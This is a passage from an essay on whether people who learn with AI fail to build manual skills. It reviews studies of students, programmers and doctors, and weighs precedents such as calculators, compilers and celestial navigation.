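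Collins and Evans later tested blind people, expecting to find where the hypothesis failed. Blind people did much better at passing as sighted than sighted people did at passing as blind. The researchers had predicted that blind people would do better, because they spend their lives talking with sighted people, while few sighted people spend much time among the blind.

Collins (2016), in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, describes two games in which he posed as a physicist. In the first, a gravitational-wave physicist set seven questions, which Collins and another physicist answered. Nine more physicists compared the answers. Seven could not tell who was who, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist. The organisers had banned mathematical questions and edited the answers to hide differences in style.

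The first game tested whether Collins could give good answers, but a reviewer has to recognise good ones. The second game, in 2015, tested both abilities. Four groups answered eight new questions, and several people marked the answers without knowing who had written them. The highest possible score was 32.

| Who answered | Marked by four gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by Collins | Marked by two social scientists unfamiliar with the field |
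|---|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 23 | 19 |
| Three physicists from other specialties | 19 | 13 | 17 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 11 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 28 | 20 |

Collins, a sociologist who had never practised any physics, scored the specialists ten points above the other physicists. When specialists did the marking, the gap was eight points. Social scientists unfamiliar with the field gave everyone nearly the same score. Collins also asked two physicists from another university, who worked on something else, to mark the answers. One rated the specialists well above everyone else, but the other's marks were close to random. Collins judged answers in this field at least as well as these two professional physicists did.

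The game also exposed a weakness in Collins's judgement. One question asked why engineers might build a detector underground. Collins thought the physicists had answered it wrongly, and he was right. He had learned years earlier that the main reason was to escape disturbances from changes in air density. Physicists had since found that this effect was small and had become more concerned about tiny ripples in the ground. He had missed the change because he now attended only about one meeting a year.

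Collins is one sociologist who had an extraordinary amount of contact with the field, so his result is weak evidence about ordinary reviewers. His answers were also general explanations, and the markers gave each one an overall grade. He did not have to find a specific error, such as a wrong sign in a long calculation, which is closer to the daily work of people who review code and contracts. Collins and Evans call their hypothesis a conjecture that may be wrong.

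### What happens when there is nobody left to talk to

Collins and Evans think interactional expertise depends on other people's practice. They expect it to fade or become distorted without regular contact with practitioners, though they say this needs testing. Collins's mistake about underground detectors is an example. He could still correct it because there were physicists to ask, and he thought a short conversation would have fixed most of his technical gaps.

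A profession that hands its manual work to AI might therefore seem safe for one generation. The first lawyers who only review drafts could learn by talking with older colleagues who used to write them. When those colleagues retire, new recruits would have to learn from people who had only talked about drafting. This version of Bainbridge's prediction could hold even if Collins and Evans are right.

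Perhaps recruits could talk with the AI instead, since it does the drafting and can discuss it at any length. Whether this would work as well is an open question. A recruit whose understanding of drafting came from the AI would share its mistakes and have trouble recognising them in its drafts.

Collins also found that experts judge work partly by who produced it. In 1996 the physicist Joe Weber published a paper that would have been sensational if true. Collins asked around and found that nobody else had read it, because Weber had lost his credibility. An outsider would have thought the paper perfectly respectable. Reviewers of AI output can't judge drafts by their source when every draft comes from the same system, so they have to learn which kinds of work that system tends to get wrong.

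### Editors, coaches, auditors and judges

Many professionals judge work they could not do as well themselves. Few editors could write the novels they improve. Arrigo Sacchi, who was never a professional footballer, coached AC Milan to two European Cups. Collins and Evans give the examples of scientific peer reviewers, who often assess work outside their own specialty, and managers of technical projects.

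Editors, coaches, peer reviewers and auditors show that a good judge doesn't need to be a great producer, but most of them have probably done some of the work. Editors have written prose, coaches have usually played as amateurs, and peer reviewers are generally working scientists. Auditors learn to prepare accounts before they check other people's, even if they have never kept a company's books for a living. As with pilots, a little practice may help far more than none, so these professions are poor evidence about people who have never done the work.

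Judges are a useful case because countries recruit them differently. English judges have usually practised as lawyers first. A German judge can start soon after her legal training and may never have represented a client on her own, although the training includes a placement with a lawyer. If lack of practice made people worse at judging legal arguments, German courts should be noticeably worse at it than English ones. Comparing them would be difficult because the two legal systems differ in many other ways.

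Judges also get help that most reviewers lack. In a contested case, each side's lawyer looks for flaws in the other's argument, so the judge rarely has to discover on her own that a document left out the decisive precedent. Someone checking an AI-drafted contract alone has no opponent to point out what is missing.

### An experiment that would separate doing from reviewing

To settle the dispute, researchers would need beginners who get the same knowledge and the same hours of training, but different practice. They could teach contract law to people who have never drafted a contract, then randomly assign them to three groups for 100 hours:

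- Producers draft contracts, and a teacher corrects them.
- Reviewers look for planted errors in finished contracts, and a teacher shows them what they missed.
- A mixed group spends half its time on each.

Afterwards, everyone would check the same AI-drafted contracts. Some should contain planted errors and others should be sound, so that nobody can get a perfect score by objecting to everything. The researchers should score omissions separately, because expectations ought to matter most for catching them.

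A reviewer can read several contracts in the time a producer takes to draft one, so the reviewers would see more examples. The researchers should leave this advantage in place, because it is one of the main reasons to think reviewing could be good training. But the test would also resemble the reviewers' training more closely, so it should include kinds of contract and error that no group has seen before. If the producers still found more errors, manual practice would clearly improve reviewing. If the reviewers did as well, an employer could train good reviewers who had never drafted anything, though they still couldn't replace the AI during an outage.

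The experiment would need about 55 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference in their average catch rates. This assumes that people catch 55% of the errors on average, that their true catch rates vary with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and that each person checks 20 faulty contracts.

In Kessel and Wickens's cursor experiment, earlier practice at controlling made students better monitors, but earlier practice at monitoring did not. The experiment has nearly the right design, but each group had only six students. The reported significance test compared the former controllers with newcomers, not with the students who had watched for equally long, and the result was only moderately strong (p < 0.05).

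The size of the advantage also depends on how people train. In an earlier experiment by Kessel and Wickens, the same students both controlled and watched, and the gap between the two roles in noticing failures was only about a fifth as large. Kessel and Wickens suspected that the students had learned to rely on visual cues from watching, and still did so when they were in control and had better information from their hands. If so, the mixed group in the contract experiment might not get the full benefit of both kinds of training. According to a review by MITRE, a US research organisation, other researchers had found signs that people notice failures better when they are not controlling the system.

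The former controllers only watched during the final test, so they got no feedback through their hands, just as a lawyer gets none from a contract. Kessel and Wickens concluded that these participants had brought to the test a better understanding of how the cursor behaved. A lawyer might gain something similar from drafting, if most of the benefit comes from making choices and seeing their consequences rather than from the feel of the controls.

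## Do people who learn with AI fail to build the skill?

To find out whether AI stops people from building a skill, researchers have to test them without it, because a score earned with AI measures the person and the software together. In the trials so far, learners who had AI produce their answers usually did worse than others when they later worked alone. Those who used it for hints, explanations or examples did about as well as learners without it, and in one set of experiments better. The randomised trials were short, so they are much better evidence about the first hours of learning than about a career.

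### School mathematics

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. *PNAS* published it in 2025. According to PsyPost, the study ran in about fifty classes in the autumn of 2023. Four 90-minute sessions covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics.

One group practised with only textbooks and notes. A second had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which, according to Knowledge at Wharton, drew on material from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. Both tools ran on GPT-4.

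| Compared with students who had no AI | Grades in practice, with AI | Grades afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | Most of the harm disappeared |

Suppose the students without AI averaged 40 points out of 100 both times. Those with GPT Base would have scored 59 in practice and 33 on their own, and those with GPT Tutor would have scored 91 in practice and about 40 on their own. A teacher who saw only the practice grades would have thought the students without AI were the weakest. Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had used GPT Base as a crutch.

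Students more than doubled their practice grades with the tutoring version, GPT Tutor, but in their abstract Bastani and colleagues claim only that it largely avoided the harm, and don't report any gain in what students could do alone. Unlike the other version, GPT Tutor both withheld answers and had the teachers' material, which may have made its help more accurate. The comparison can't show how much each change contributed.

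### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a similar test on adults in research at Anthropic. They recruited 52 programmers to learn Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) that lets a Python program do several things at once. None had used Trio before, but only four had less than four years' programming experience, and 29 had seven or more. *ИИ-помощники могут мешать новичкам учиться* (2026), a Russian news report, nevertheless calls the participants mostly beginners.

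Participants had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs, with instructions and web search available. Half also had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and write the whole solution if asked. The researchers told all participants to work as fast as possible and paid them a flat fee. Afterwards, everyone took a 27-point quiz without AI, which tested the ideas behind the library, reading code and finding faults, but not writing code.

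The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average out of 27 (p = 0.010), a gap of about 15 percentage points. Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, and Anthropic gives the averages as 50% and 67%. If the scores in each group followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the group without AI would outscore one from the AI group about 70% of the time. The sample is small, and a 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about one point to about seven.

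The AI group gained little time in return. They finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, all of them completed the second program, while four of the 26 people without AI did not.

The gap between the groups was largest on debugging questions. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors while working, and the typical AI user only one. Some errors in Trio are hard to fix without understanding how the library works, such as forgetting to tell the program to wait for a function it has started. People without AI ran into more of these errors and had to work out the cause. This fits Bainbridge's view that people learn a process by acting on it and seeing what happens, though Shen and Tamkin had not planned the analysis by question type.

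AI users who typed out the assistant's code by hand took longer than those who pasted it into their program, but the two groups scored about the same on the quiz. Manual work probably teaches people something because they have to make decisions, which copying out finished code doesn't require.

The AI users also scored 50% on the quiz, which is some way from "never" learning. Everyone did the tasks before taking the quiz, so it is unclear how much of that score came from the session and how much from general experience. The trial shows that the AI users learned less in the same time, which would become never-skilling only if they never caught up.

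### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 AI users into six groups by how they used the assistant.

| What participants did | Number of people | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
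| Repeatedly had the AI check or fix their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had the AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged 69%, about the same as participants without AI. The other 12 averaged 33%. So the whole difference between participants with and without AI came from about half of the AI group.

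Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the results don't establish that programmers can use AI safely if they ask it to explain things. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or better programmers, and might have scored well anyway. The people who kept asking the AI to fix their code were the slowest and did worst, perhaps because they were already struggling. The 86% also comes from only two people. To test whether asking for explanations helps, researchers would need to assign programmers at random to do it or not.

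Most participants tried to understand what they were doing. Of the 25 AI users whose recordings were available, 21 asked for at least one explanation and the other four asked only for code. The average harm might be larger in a workplace where more people hand the job to the AI. Shen and Tamkin also expect more harm from coding agents, which leave the user even less to do than a chat assistant does. That is plausible, but they did not test an agent.

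### When AI examples helped

Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Learning not cheating*, found the opposite effect in writing. In their experiments, people who practised writing cover letters with an AI tool put in less effort but later wrote better letters without it. Members of the public surveyed beforehand had expected people to learn less by practising with the tool than without it.

*Coach not crutch* (2025), another version of the same paper, reports a further experiment in which some participants only read a letter written by the AI and could not practise. They did as well as those who had practised with the tool, so most of the learning seems to have come from seeing the example. Lira and colleagues appropriately limit their claim to an "existence proof" that AI can improve learning.

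Participants improved at writing letters by reading one, which counts against the premise that people acquire a skill only by using it. However, they were probably not complete beginners, since most adults have written some kind of letter and many have applied for a job. The example may have shown them how to use skills they already had.

People can learn most of what they need to write a cover letter by reading one, such as what to include and in what order. They learn much less about debugging from a correct program, because it no longer contains the faults or any record of the search for them. This might explain why examples helped letter writers while finished code did little for programmers. Researchers could test this by showing learners a record of someone finding a fault, including the false starts, instead of the repaired program.

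AI-written code doesn't always harm learners either. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners who used Codex, an early code generator from OpenAI, completed more of their programming exercises than beginners without it, made fewer errors and took 57% as long. The two groups did about equally well on a test without AI straight afterwards. A week later, the Codex group did slightly better, though the difference could have been due to chance.

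One likely reason is that the beginners also had to modify programs by hand during training, a task on which the two groups did equally well. The generator helped them write a program, but they had to understand it well enough to change it. The programming was much simpler than most professional work, so the result is weak evidence about a junior engineer who relies on AI for a large system.

### What separates harmful from helpful use

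In the harmful cases, the AI mostly did the part of the work that the test later measured. The Turkish students could get answers from GPT Base but had to find them on their own in the test. The programmers who handed their coding to the AI avoided the errors that would have taught them to debug. By contrast, students using GPT Tutor still had to solve the problems themselves, and beginners using Codex still had to change programs by hand.

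AI can also give learners more work to do by hand. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a Python course for which AI generated 40 practice problems per module, from true-or-false questions to faulty programs that students had to repair. Six people checked every problem, and students took the final exam in person. Students in such a course get extra practice as long as they don't ask another AI for the answers.

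That condition is hard to enforce outside a classroom. An employer can provide an assistant that gives only hints, but a trainee with a deadline can open an ordinary chatbot in another window. The learning modes that AI companies now offer also depend on the user choosing the slower option, and the people who would benefit most may be the least likely to choose it.

### From an hour to a career

A short trial can estimate how much less a person learns in the first few hours with AI, but it can't show whether later practice makes up for it. The learning curve used earlier for pilots rises steeply at first and then levels off, so a person who starts behind could still catch up with practice.

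As a hypothetical example with invented numbers, suppose an hour with AI teaches as much as half an hour of manual practice, or only six minutes of it if the learner has the AI do nearly all the work.

| How the person learns | Skill after 20 hours | Skill after 85 hours | Skill after 250 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand throughout | 39% | 88% | 99.8% |
| With AI for 20 hours (worth half), then by hand | 22% | 85% | 99.8% |
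| With AI throughout, each hour worth half | 22% | 65% | 96% |
| With AI throughout, each hour worth a tenth | 5% | 19% | 46% |

The people in the second and third rows are equally skilled after 20 hours, so a trial that stopped there would show no difference between them. By 85 hours, one has almost caught up with those who learned by hand and the other is 23 points behind. How people work after the trial matters most in the long run. The person who hands over nearly everything still has less than half the maximum skill after 250 hours.

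The model leaves out the possibility that AI lets people get through more work. A trainee who learned half as much from each task but completed twice as many would learn the same amount overall. AI saved Shen and Tamkin's participants too little time to make up the difference this way, but today's agents save much more.

It also assumes that using AI doesn't change how people practise later, which may be too optimistic. Liu (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks including mathematics and reading comprehension. AI helped while people had it, but afterwards they did worse alone and were more likely to give up. Liu suggests that AI teaches people to expect immediate answers. If that habit lasts, a learner who started with AI would also get less from later manual practice, and the early gap could widen.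 The trials don't show whether it lasts, and it would hardly matter for a career if it faded within a day.

The longest record comes from an observational study, *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026). It followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users whose records showed stronger signs of AI-assisted practice improved more slowly. The study found no such link among users who had been on the rosters of two elite competitions. Among people who had started in the AI era and reached one of those competitions, where AI is forbidden, those whose habits had shifted furthest towards the pattern that suggests AI-assisted practice tended to perform better.

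The study's explanation is that some programmers use AI to add to their practice and others to replace it, and that only those who add to it tend to qualify. This is consistent with Shen and Tamkin's six groups. But ordinary users may turn to AI because they have stopped improving. Looking only at people who qualified also leaves out anyone whose skill suffered too much to qualify, so the qualifiers' good results can't show that AI helped them.

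A randomised trial over several months would avoid these problems, but people assigned to work without AI might secretly use it. In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilot studies, 35% and then about 25% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and the researchers had to switch to a recruitment platform where they could record participants' screens. Over a year at a company, secret use would make the two groups more alike and hide part of the effect. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that records of AI use cover millions of interactions but rarely measure learning, while experiments that do measure it have at most about a thousand participants.

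### Medical training

Medicine is where never-skilling could do the most direct harm, but the evidence there is weaker than in programming. Ke and colleagues set out the danger in *AI-induced never-skilling in medical education*, which *Nature Medicine* published in 2026. Cottingham (2026), in *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education*, summarises the three ways in which they think it happens:

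- AI supplies the answer, so the student never learns to reason from symptoms to a diagnosis.
- The student doesn't learn when to trust the AI and when to check it.
- The student loses the habit of monitoring his own reasoning, and so fails to notice when he is unsure.

The mathematics and programming trials support the first of these, at least over a few hours. Inexperienced medical students readily followed misleading AI explanations, which is consistent with the second, but they had not trained with AI, so such training can't explain their trust. Shen and Tamkin's trial provides some evidence against the third. The AI users reported learning less than the others did, and some wrote that they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding. They noticed what they were missing, but they had spent only an hour with an unfamiliar tool. A student who has used AI for years may not know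 what he missed.

Ke and colleagues use the term "false proficiency" for competence that disappears when the AI is taken away, which describes the Turkish students well. It would be harder to detect in a hospital, because a supervisor reading a trainee's notes sees good diagnoses whether or not the trainee could have made them alone. The supervisor would have to test the trainee without AI to tell the difference.

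According to *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, Ke and colleagues also rely on the expertise reversal effect, in which guidance that helps a beginner can become useless or even disruptive once the person knows the subject. The effect alone seems to be a reason to give beginners more help, but Ke and colleagues want students to reason independently before they use AI as a clinical tool. These positions are compatible only if guidance differs from being given the answer. A worked example shows the student how a diagnosis follows from the symptoms, while an AI system that names the disease may leave out that step.

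The same article points out that a doctor with long general experience can still be a beginner with a rare disease. If so, never-skilling isn't confined to students. Shen and Tamkin's participants were in much the same position, because most had programmed for years but did not know Trio.

Researchers had not shown by mid-2026 that AI causes never-skilling in clinical trainees. According to the Russian news report from July, Ke and colleagues acknowledged this and based their argument on learning theory and early results from other fields, including Shen and Tamkin's. Monnerat, in *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education*, describes Ke and colleagues' article as a risk model and research agenda rather than proof. The survey of senior medical students that Ong and colleagues discussed doesn't establish the effect either, because it relied on self-reports.

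Cottingham mentions a study in which radiology residents made fewer errors after examining X-rays with AI, and contrasts it with one in which experienced doctors seemed to get worse. Laurah Turner, who runs AI education at the University of Cincinnati's medical school, told her that the two studies were not really comparable because they involved different specialties, people and designs, and that nobody had yet done the research for a proper comparison.

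### The Polish colonoscopy study

People most often cite a study of experienced doctors as evidence that AI erodes medical skill. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors at several Polish centres performed without AI before and after those centres began using it in other colonoscopies.

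Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, HMP Global Learning Network reports. The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5, p = 0.0089) would mean 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma per 1,000, with a confidence interval of 16 to 105.

The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex. Men and people over 60 are more likely to have adenomas, so an increase in younger or female patients would have lowered the rate even if the doctors had stayed equally good. With the adjustment, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after the centres adopted AI. Without it, the two percentages imply a drop in the odds of about 27%.

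The study's main weakness is that it had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Anything else that changed at the same time, such as a heavier workload, could have contributed to the fall in detection. Patients examined without AI after its introduction may also have differed from earlier ones in ways the researchers didn't record, especially if doctors chose when to use it. If detection had fallen by four points at similar clinics without AI over the same months, AI could explain only two of the six points. Budzyń and colleagues stressed the limits of an observational study and called for more research, according to Scimex.

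Even if AI caused the whole drop, the doctors may have searched less carefully because they were used to a system that alerted them, rather than lost any ability to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues described a negative effect on doctors' "behaviour", which covers both possibilities. If the doctors had only become careless, a reminder might be enough, without the practice needed to rebuild a lost skill.

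The study can't show how well trainees will do if they learn with the markings on the screen from their first day. To find out, teaching hospitals could randomly assign trainees to learn with or without AI, then switch it off for everyone and count how many adenomas each group finds. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the Polish one, they would need about 820 test examinations in each group, or more if some trainees are much better than others.

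## When has a profession lost a manual skill without harm?

People who train with AI and never learn to do the work by hand may still produce work that is just as good. Engineers once multiplied with slide rules and looked up logarithms in printed tables. Few working engineers could do either quickly today, and their bridges are no worse. An employer who kept paying for slide-rule practice in case the calculators failed would have wasted the money. Bainbridge's prediction about later generations of workers could therefore be right without being a reason to worry, if those workers don't need the skill they lack.

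This is a strong objection, since no generation can keep practising everything its predecessors knew. But the best-known examples don't all support it equally well. Programmers did give up writing machine code, but pupils with calculators never stopped learning arithmetic, and the US Navy gave up navigating by the stars and later reversed that decision.

### Calculators

Hodgen, Foster and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three*, summarise two meta-analyses of handheld calculators in schools. Hembree and Dessart pooled 79 studies in 1986, and Ellington pooled 54 in 2003. Both expressed the results as effect sizes:

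effect size = (average score of pupils taught with calculators − average score of pupils taught without) / standard deviation of the scores

| What the test measured | Hembree and Dessart | Ellington |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation, with no calculator in the test | +0.14 | −0.02 |
| Calculation, with a calculator in the test | +0.64 | +0.32 |
| Problem-solving | +0.20 | +0.22 |

An effect of 0.14 is small. If scores follow a bell curve, the average pupil taught with a calculator would beat about 55% of those taught without one. Ellington's −0.02 is practically zero. So pupils who had learned with calculators could still calculate about as well as others when teachers took the calculators away.

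Nine- and ten-year-olds were an exception. In seven studies of them, Hembree and Dessart found an effect of −0.15, which would put the average calculator user ahead of only 44% of non-users. The international TIMSS tests of 2007 fit this pattern. Ten-year-olds scored lower in countries that allowed unrestricted calculator use, while fourteen-year-olds scored higher. Countries differ in many other ways, so the TIMSS results are only weak additional evidence.

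Most of the studies in Ellington's analysis tested pupils immediately after the lessons, and too few retested them later to show whether the skill lasted. The National Mathematics Advisory Panel's *Final Report*, written for the US president in 2008, found only 11 studies of calculator use that met its standards, all but one at least 20 years old. In those studies, calculators had little or no effect over periods of up to a year. The panel still warned that calculators could harm fluency if they kept children from learning to recall number facts automatically.

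The larger problem with the example is that schools never stopped teaching arithmetic. The studies compare arithmetic lessons with and without calculators, so they provide little evidence about pupils who never learn arithmetic. According to the *National curriculum in England mathematics programmes of study*, schools should introduce calculators only near the end of primary school, and only if pupils' written and mental arithmetic is secure. The American panel wanted no calculators on test questions that measure computation.

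There is also some evidence that it matters whether people learn a skill before they use the tool that replaces it. *Use of Calculators* (Cavanagh, 2008) reports a study by Rittle-Johnson and Kmicikewycz in which calculators made no difference to pupils who already understood multiplication well but had a negative effect on those who struggled with it.

### Compilers

Programmers are a much better example of a profession that really lost a skill. A computer runs machine code, long strings of numbers that stand for very simple instructions, such as copying a value from one place to another. Early programmers wrote these instructions themselves. Most programmers now write in a more readable language, such as C or Rust, and a program called a compiler translates it into machine code. They have never written machine code themselves, except perhaps in a university exercise. This is never-skilling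 across almost an entire profession, and it has done little harm.

Programmers can leave machine code to compilers partly because the fixed specification of C defines what each valid line means, so anyone can check whether a compiler has translated it correctly. A compiler also normally produces the same machine code from the same program and settings, so engineers can reproduce a fault and trace it. And some specialists still read and write machine code, including people who build compilers, analyse malicious software or speed up video players.

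The programmer also keeps a complete description of the program in a form he can read. If the program does the wrong thing, he corrects that text and compiles it again, so nobody has to repair the machine code. He still decides what the program does, though he no longer translates it himself.

The arrangement fails when the specification leaves out something that matters. Suppose a programmer adds a line that wipes a password from memory after use. Nothing reads that memory again, so an optimising compiler may delete the line. The specification allows this because the program's results stay the same. The program still passes its ordinary tests, but the password remains in memory, where an attacker could find it. The problem isn't visible in the source code, so security specialists sometimes inspect the machine code.

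Unlike a programming language, English has no specification that defines what each instruction does. This weakens the comparison people sometimes make when they describe generative AI as the next compiler, with English as the programming language. A manager who asks for "a page where customers can change their address" hasn't said whether they may change it after the parcel has left. The AI has to choose, and it may choose differently the next time she asks. Making the AI produce the same page every time would not solve this, because it could repeat a bad choice.

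Companies also tend to keep the code that the AI wrote rather than the request that produced it. When something goes wrong later, somebody has to change that code, or ask an AI to change it and judge the result. A company that kept precise requirements and thorough tests, and regenerated the code from them, would be more like a programmer with a compiler. It would also need people who could write those requirements.

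### Navigating by the stars

A navigator can find a ship's position by measuring the angles of stars above the horizon with a sextant and working through tables. Midshipmen at the US Naval Academy learned to do this for more than a century, sometimes entering 20 figures for a single star. GPS then made the skill look pointless, because it is accurate to within feet, while a skilled navigator with a sextant may get within 1.5 miles.

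| Year | What the Navy did |
|---|---|
| 1998 | The Naval Academy cut its full course |
| 2000 | The Navy's officer training programme at other universities stopped teaching the subject |
| 2006 | The academy removed it from the curriculum, and the fleet ended all training |
| 2011 | Training returned for ships' navigators |
| 2015 | The academy brought back three hours of teaching |

These dates come from the Navy's own account, Arneson's *Charting a New Course* (2015), and from Military Times' *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation* (2015). The Navy also planned to resume training for enlisted sailors in autumn 2016.

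The academy's deputy head of navigation told Military Times that the Navy had dropped the subject "because computers are great", and that the problem was the lack of a backup. News reports emphasised the threat of cyber attacks, but Arneson writes that these are not the most likely cause of a failure, and lists worn-out equipment, electrical faults and satellite malfunctions as other possible causes.

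No known disaster forced the Navy to resume teaching celestial navigation. Michigan Public (2016) mentions that a Navy ship had run aground partly because of problems with electronic navigation. This was probably the USS *Guardian*, which hit a Philippine reef in 2013 after its digital chart showed the reef miles from its true position. The crew could have used a sextant to find their ship's position, but not the reef's.

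The Navy went without the skill for years and apparently came to no harm, because GPS kept working. Its leaders still decided to bring the skill back as a backup in case GPS failed, and the years without a failure don't prove them wrong.

Ocean Navigator points out that the academy's three hours of instruction are a survey that leaves out the core practical work with a sextant. Most officers therefore learn that celestial navigation exists and roughly how it works, but could not take over if GPS failed. The ship would then need one of the navigators who had received the fuller training.

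The Navy could restore celestial navigation fairly easily because the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it, and one of the academy's instructors shared his materials. Another source of expertise had disappeared before then. In the early 1980s, a retired Navy captain founded the Navigation Foundation to keep the country's celestial navigators in touch in case of a national emergency. It had more than 500 members at its peak but disbanded in 2002, by which time, he said, the old navigators had died.

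### Conditions for a harmless loss

The three cases suggest four conditions under which a profession can let a skill go.

| | Compilers | GPS at sea | Calculators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the tool reliable, and does it fail visibly? | Very reliable, but a few faults are silent | Reliable; a dead receiver is obvious, a false signal is not | Very reliable; most errors come from pressing the wrong key |
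| Can people check the output by other means? | By running and testing the program | By radar, landmarks and depth near land, and by the stars far from it | By estimating the answer |
| Does a higher skill depend on the lost one? | Rarely | Probably not | Not on using a slide rule, but probably on multiplication |
| Do enough specialists remain? | Yes | Some, partly outside the Navy | Schools still teach everyone |

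A pupil who multiplies 48 by 52 on a calculator and sees 24,960 can tell that he has pressed an extra key, because 50 × 50 is 2,500. The correct answer is 2,496. He needs some arithmetic to make that check, but much less than he would need to work without the calculator.

The number of specialists needed depends on whether one person's repair helps everyone. When an engineer fixes a fault in a compiler, every programmer who installs the new version benefits, so a small number of engineers can support millions of users. A navigator with a sextant can help only the ship he is on, so if GPS failed everywhere, the Navy would need a navigator who can use a sextant on every ship.

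Grover's *Neverskilling* sorts medical skills in a similar way. He thinks doctors can safely leave complicated dose calculations, such as those for chemotherapy, to electronic prescribing systems, provided hospitals audit the systems and build in safety checks. He considers spotting growths during a colonoscopy only partly replaceable, because the AI may be unavailable or may meet a case unlike those in its training data. He considers clinical reasoning hard to hand over, since a doctor needs her own understanding of an illness to recognise when a suggestion doesn't fit. This is one physician's opinion, but his conditions are more useful than a general judgment about AI.

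Grover reports that AI often raises the detection of adenomas in colonoscopy by 20% or more. In the Polish study, detection without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% of patients after doctors began using AI in other examinations. A 20% improvement on 28.4% would be a gain of 5.7 percentage points with AI, compared with a loss of 6.0 points without it. If AI caused both changes, then by this rough estimate patients as a whole would benefit once doctors used it in just over half of all examinations (6.0 / (5.7 + 6.0) = 51%). Patients examined without it would still be worse off, and they might all be at hospitals that can't afford the system.

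### Does generative AI meet the conditions?

Reliability varies greatly between tasks. The 19 known faults in Sumner's port of Bun amount to about one for every 28,000 lines of the original program, which is impressive even if others remain. But the job was unusually like a compiler's, because the original program specified what the new one should do. Consultation notes have no such specification, and many of the British general practitioners who used AI to write theirs reported errors in at least one document in ten.

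Generative AI's failures are harder to see. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers failed to fix most of the silent defects that the researchers had planted in AI-written code. The result measures how often people catch such errors, not how often AI makes them. A more reliable system would make fewer errors, but the remaining ones could be just as hard to see.

Employers also have to establish that a tool is reliable while they still have people who can do the work without it, so that they can compare the results. When the Navy began to trust GPS, it had many officers who could use a sextant. A law firm that waits until its last experienced drafters have retired will find it much harder to tell whether the AI's contracts are as good as theirs were. A finding that the AI is reliable may also become outdated, because AI companies replace their models, whereas a programmer can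 keep using the same version of a compiler for years.

People can check some AI output by other means, such as running a program or opening a cited source. The best checks are independent of the tool. For example, a GPS fault doesn't affect a sextant reading of the stars. Two AI systems may have been trained on much of the same text and could miss the same problems, as Litvak's AI reviewers seemed to do with some omissions.

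The hardest condition to settle is whether a higher skill depends on the manual one. A lawyer who never learns to format citations has probably lost nothing else. If she never learns to draft, she may also be worse at noticing what is missing from a draft, though the experiments so far can't separate the effect of practice from that of knowledge. Rittle-Johnson and Kmicikewycz's study gives reason for caution, because the calculator had a negative effect on the pupils who lacked the basic skill. Until there is better evidence, it seems unwise to assume that professionals can lose drafting, diagnosis or debugging as harmlessly as they lost the slide rule.

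There are enough specialists for now because most professionals learned their work before AI could do it. Their skill makes AI look safer than it may be later, as Bainbridge thought former manual operators did for automated plants. Errors in contracts and diagnoses, like problems on ships, have to be corrected one at a time, whereas one repair to a compiler can help everyone who uses it. Law and medicine would therefore need far more specialists than compilers do, and somebody would have to pay to train them.

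### The calculator analogy in medicine

Doctors disagree about how reassuring the calculator is as a precedent for AI. In a June 2026 editorial in *npj Digital Medicine*, Ong and colleagues write that people once feared calculators would destroy pupils' basic mathematical skills and make them lazy. They say these fears proved unfounded because education systems protected the core skills while shifting the emphasis to higher-order reasoning. But they also report the worry that the analogy is imperfect, since AI is moving into judgement, interpretation and communication, which are central to a doctor's expertise.

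"Unfounded" is a little strong, given the results for nine- and ten-year-olds and the lack of long-term studies. But even if the word is right, the analogy doesn't support leaving diagnosis to AI. Schools avoided the harm by continuing to teach arithmetic and testing it without calculators. Medical schools that followed their example would keep teaching students to diagnose patients without AI.

The objection that AI takes over some of the judgement is also a good one. A pupil with a calculator still has to decide what to multiply and what the answer means. An AI system that diagnoses the disease does the part that a medical student most needs to learn. A closer medical equivalent of a calculator is software that works out a dose after the doctor has chosen the drug.

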